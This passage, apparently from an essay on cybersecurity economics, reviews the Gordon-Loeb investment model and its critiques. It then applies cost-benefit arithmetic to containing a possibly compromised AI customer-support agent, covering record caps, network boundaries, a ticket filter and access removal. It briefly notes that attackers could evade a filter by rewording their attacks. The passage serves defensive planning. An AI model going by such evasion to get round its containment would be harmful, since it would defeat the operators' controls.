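That older model asks how much a company should spend, rather than whether one measure is worth its price. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, considered a company protecting one set of information against one threat in a single period. The loss from a breach is fixed. Let $L$ now be that loss multiplied by the probability of an attack, and let $v$ be the chance that an attack succeeds with no further spending. Spending $z$ lowers that chance to $S(z, v)$, so the expected net benefit is

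$$[v - S(z, v)]\,L - z.$$

Each extra dollar helps less than the one before, so the company should stop when the next dollar saves only a dollar. Gordon and Loeb worked this out for two families of functions:

$$S = \frac{v}{(\alpha z + 1)^{\beta}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad S = v^{\alpha z + 1},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how productive the spending is. In both families, the best amount is always below $1/e$, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss $vL$. It is often much lower. With the second family, it can also be best to spend nothing on the most vulnerable information, because protecting it costs too much.

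Maryland Smith Research's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026) still recommends the 37 percent figure as a general cap on budgets for AI-driven threats.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit holds for every function that meets their conditions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it doesn't. He used functions in which enough spending removes the threat almost completely, and found cases where the best amount to spend approaches 50 percent of the expected loss. When he dropped one smoothness condition, it approached 100 percent. He also points out that there is no reason to think either of the original families of functions describes a real company. *SECAdvisor* (2023), which presents a planning tool based on such models, acknowledges that their parameters are hard to estimate in practice.

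Other changes to the assumptions can also raise the limit. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also decides rationally how much to spend, and finds that a defender may do best to invest up to the full potential loss. *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues, 2021) reviews a version that counts harm to outsiders, in which the limit for society passes 100 percent of the company's own expected loss once outsiders lose about 1.72 times as much as the company. Outsiders' losses could easily reach that level if someone stole the records of 200,000 customers.

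For the support agent, 37 percent of the expected loss is about $188,000. The boundaries cost $250,000 and still bring a net gain, so a manager who treated the 37 percent as a cap would wrongly reject them. The model assumes that the company can stop spending at any point. If that were true of boundaries, and they followed the first family with $\beta = 1$, fitted to the example's figures, the company should spend only about $119,000 and would gain about $202,000.

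A half-finished boundary, though, is often worth less than half as much as a finished one. If two routes to the billing data are open, for example, the company saves nothing until it closes both. Gordon and Loeb's model rules out this pattern by assuming that the first dollar always helps most. They also say that they didn't model one investment protecting several sets of information with related risks, which is what a network boundary does. And they exclude catastrophic losses, which a company most wants to contain.

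The model's assumption of a fixed loss is easier to correct. Krutilla and colleagues reinterpret vulnerability as the share of value that an attack would destroy, so spending can reduce the damage. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, let spending affect both probability and loss. The model is still a useful reminder to compare each additional dollar spent with the loss it prevents, but its 37 percent figure is a poor budget rule for containment.

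### Choosing on a fixed budget

The company has to split the $250,000 into its parts to choose among measures. The costs in the table are invented. The table also adds a package of patching, stronger authentication and a ticket filter, which together halve the chance of compromise.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Yearly saving on its own | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on customer records | $30,000 | $158,000 | $128,000 |
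| Separate account and network rules | $170,000 | $200,000 | $30,000 |
| Independent payment check | $50,000 | $40,000 | −$10,000 |
| Entry package | $60,000 | $255,000 | $195,000 |

The payment check costs more than it saves here, although the three boundaries together are worth their cost. The company would gain more by leaving the check out, unless it also protects payments that other agents request.

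The savings can't simply be added when a measure changes the probability of compromise. Once the entry package halves that probability, every boundary saves half as much. Four measures give 16 combinations, so the company can compare them all in a spreadsheet. On a budget of $250,000, the best combination is the record cap and the entry package, which cost $90,000 and bring a net gain of about $244,000. The company should leave the rest of the budget unspent, because adding the separate account and the network rules would cost another $170,000, which exceeds the budget, and would save only $100,000.

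This result depends on the entry package halving the chance of compromise. With the record cap in place, the package pays for itself only if it lowers that chance by at least 17 percent, and a filter that attackers can evade by rewording their attacks might not achieve that.

The averages also don't show how bad the worst years can be. With the cap and the entry package, the company still has a 2.5 percent chance each year of losing $6 million or more, compared with 1 percent with all three boundaries and no entry package. A company that couldn't survive such a loss might reasonably choose the boundaries, even though their average gain is lower. It could also insure against the loss. Krutilla and colleagues cite a model in which some companies do best with a mix of insurance and security spending, and others with insurance alone.

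### When removing access is cheaper

The most expensive boundary in the table combines the agent's new account with network rules that block the same access. At Forrester's rate of $78 an hour, the ten days of engineering for the account cost about $6,200. If removing the permissions works in 80 percent of compromises, it saves $200,000 a year on its own. The network rules can then save at most another $50,000 on this agent. They may still be worthwhile if they protect many other systems.

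The agent doesn't need access to billing or code, so removing that access doesn't affect its work. When an agent does need the access, the company has to compare three amounts: the cost of doing the work another way, the expected loss from leaving the access open, and the cost of containing a compromise plus the expected loss that remains. Removing the access is best when the first amount is the smallest.

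Suppose the support agent requests 30 refunds a day, and an employee could enter each one in two minutes. At $60 an hour, the employee's time costs about $22,000 a year. Leaving the access open has an expected cost of $50,000 (5 percent of $1.0 million), and the payment check costs $50,000 and leaves $10,000 in expected losses. The company should have the employee enter the refunds, as long as the employee reads the tickets. Above about 68 refunds a day, the employee's time costs more than the expected loss from leaving the access open.

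The same comparison applies to the whole agent. With the record cap, the entry package and the new account, the company spends about $96,000 in the first year and still expects to lose $76,000. If each ticket saves $5 of staff time, the agent has to handle about 94 tickets a day to cover both amounts, before counting the cost of the model. At 500 tickets a day it easily covers them, but an agent with the same access that answers only 20 doesn't, because the possible loss depends on what an agent can reach and hardly at all on how much work it does.
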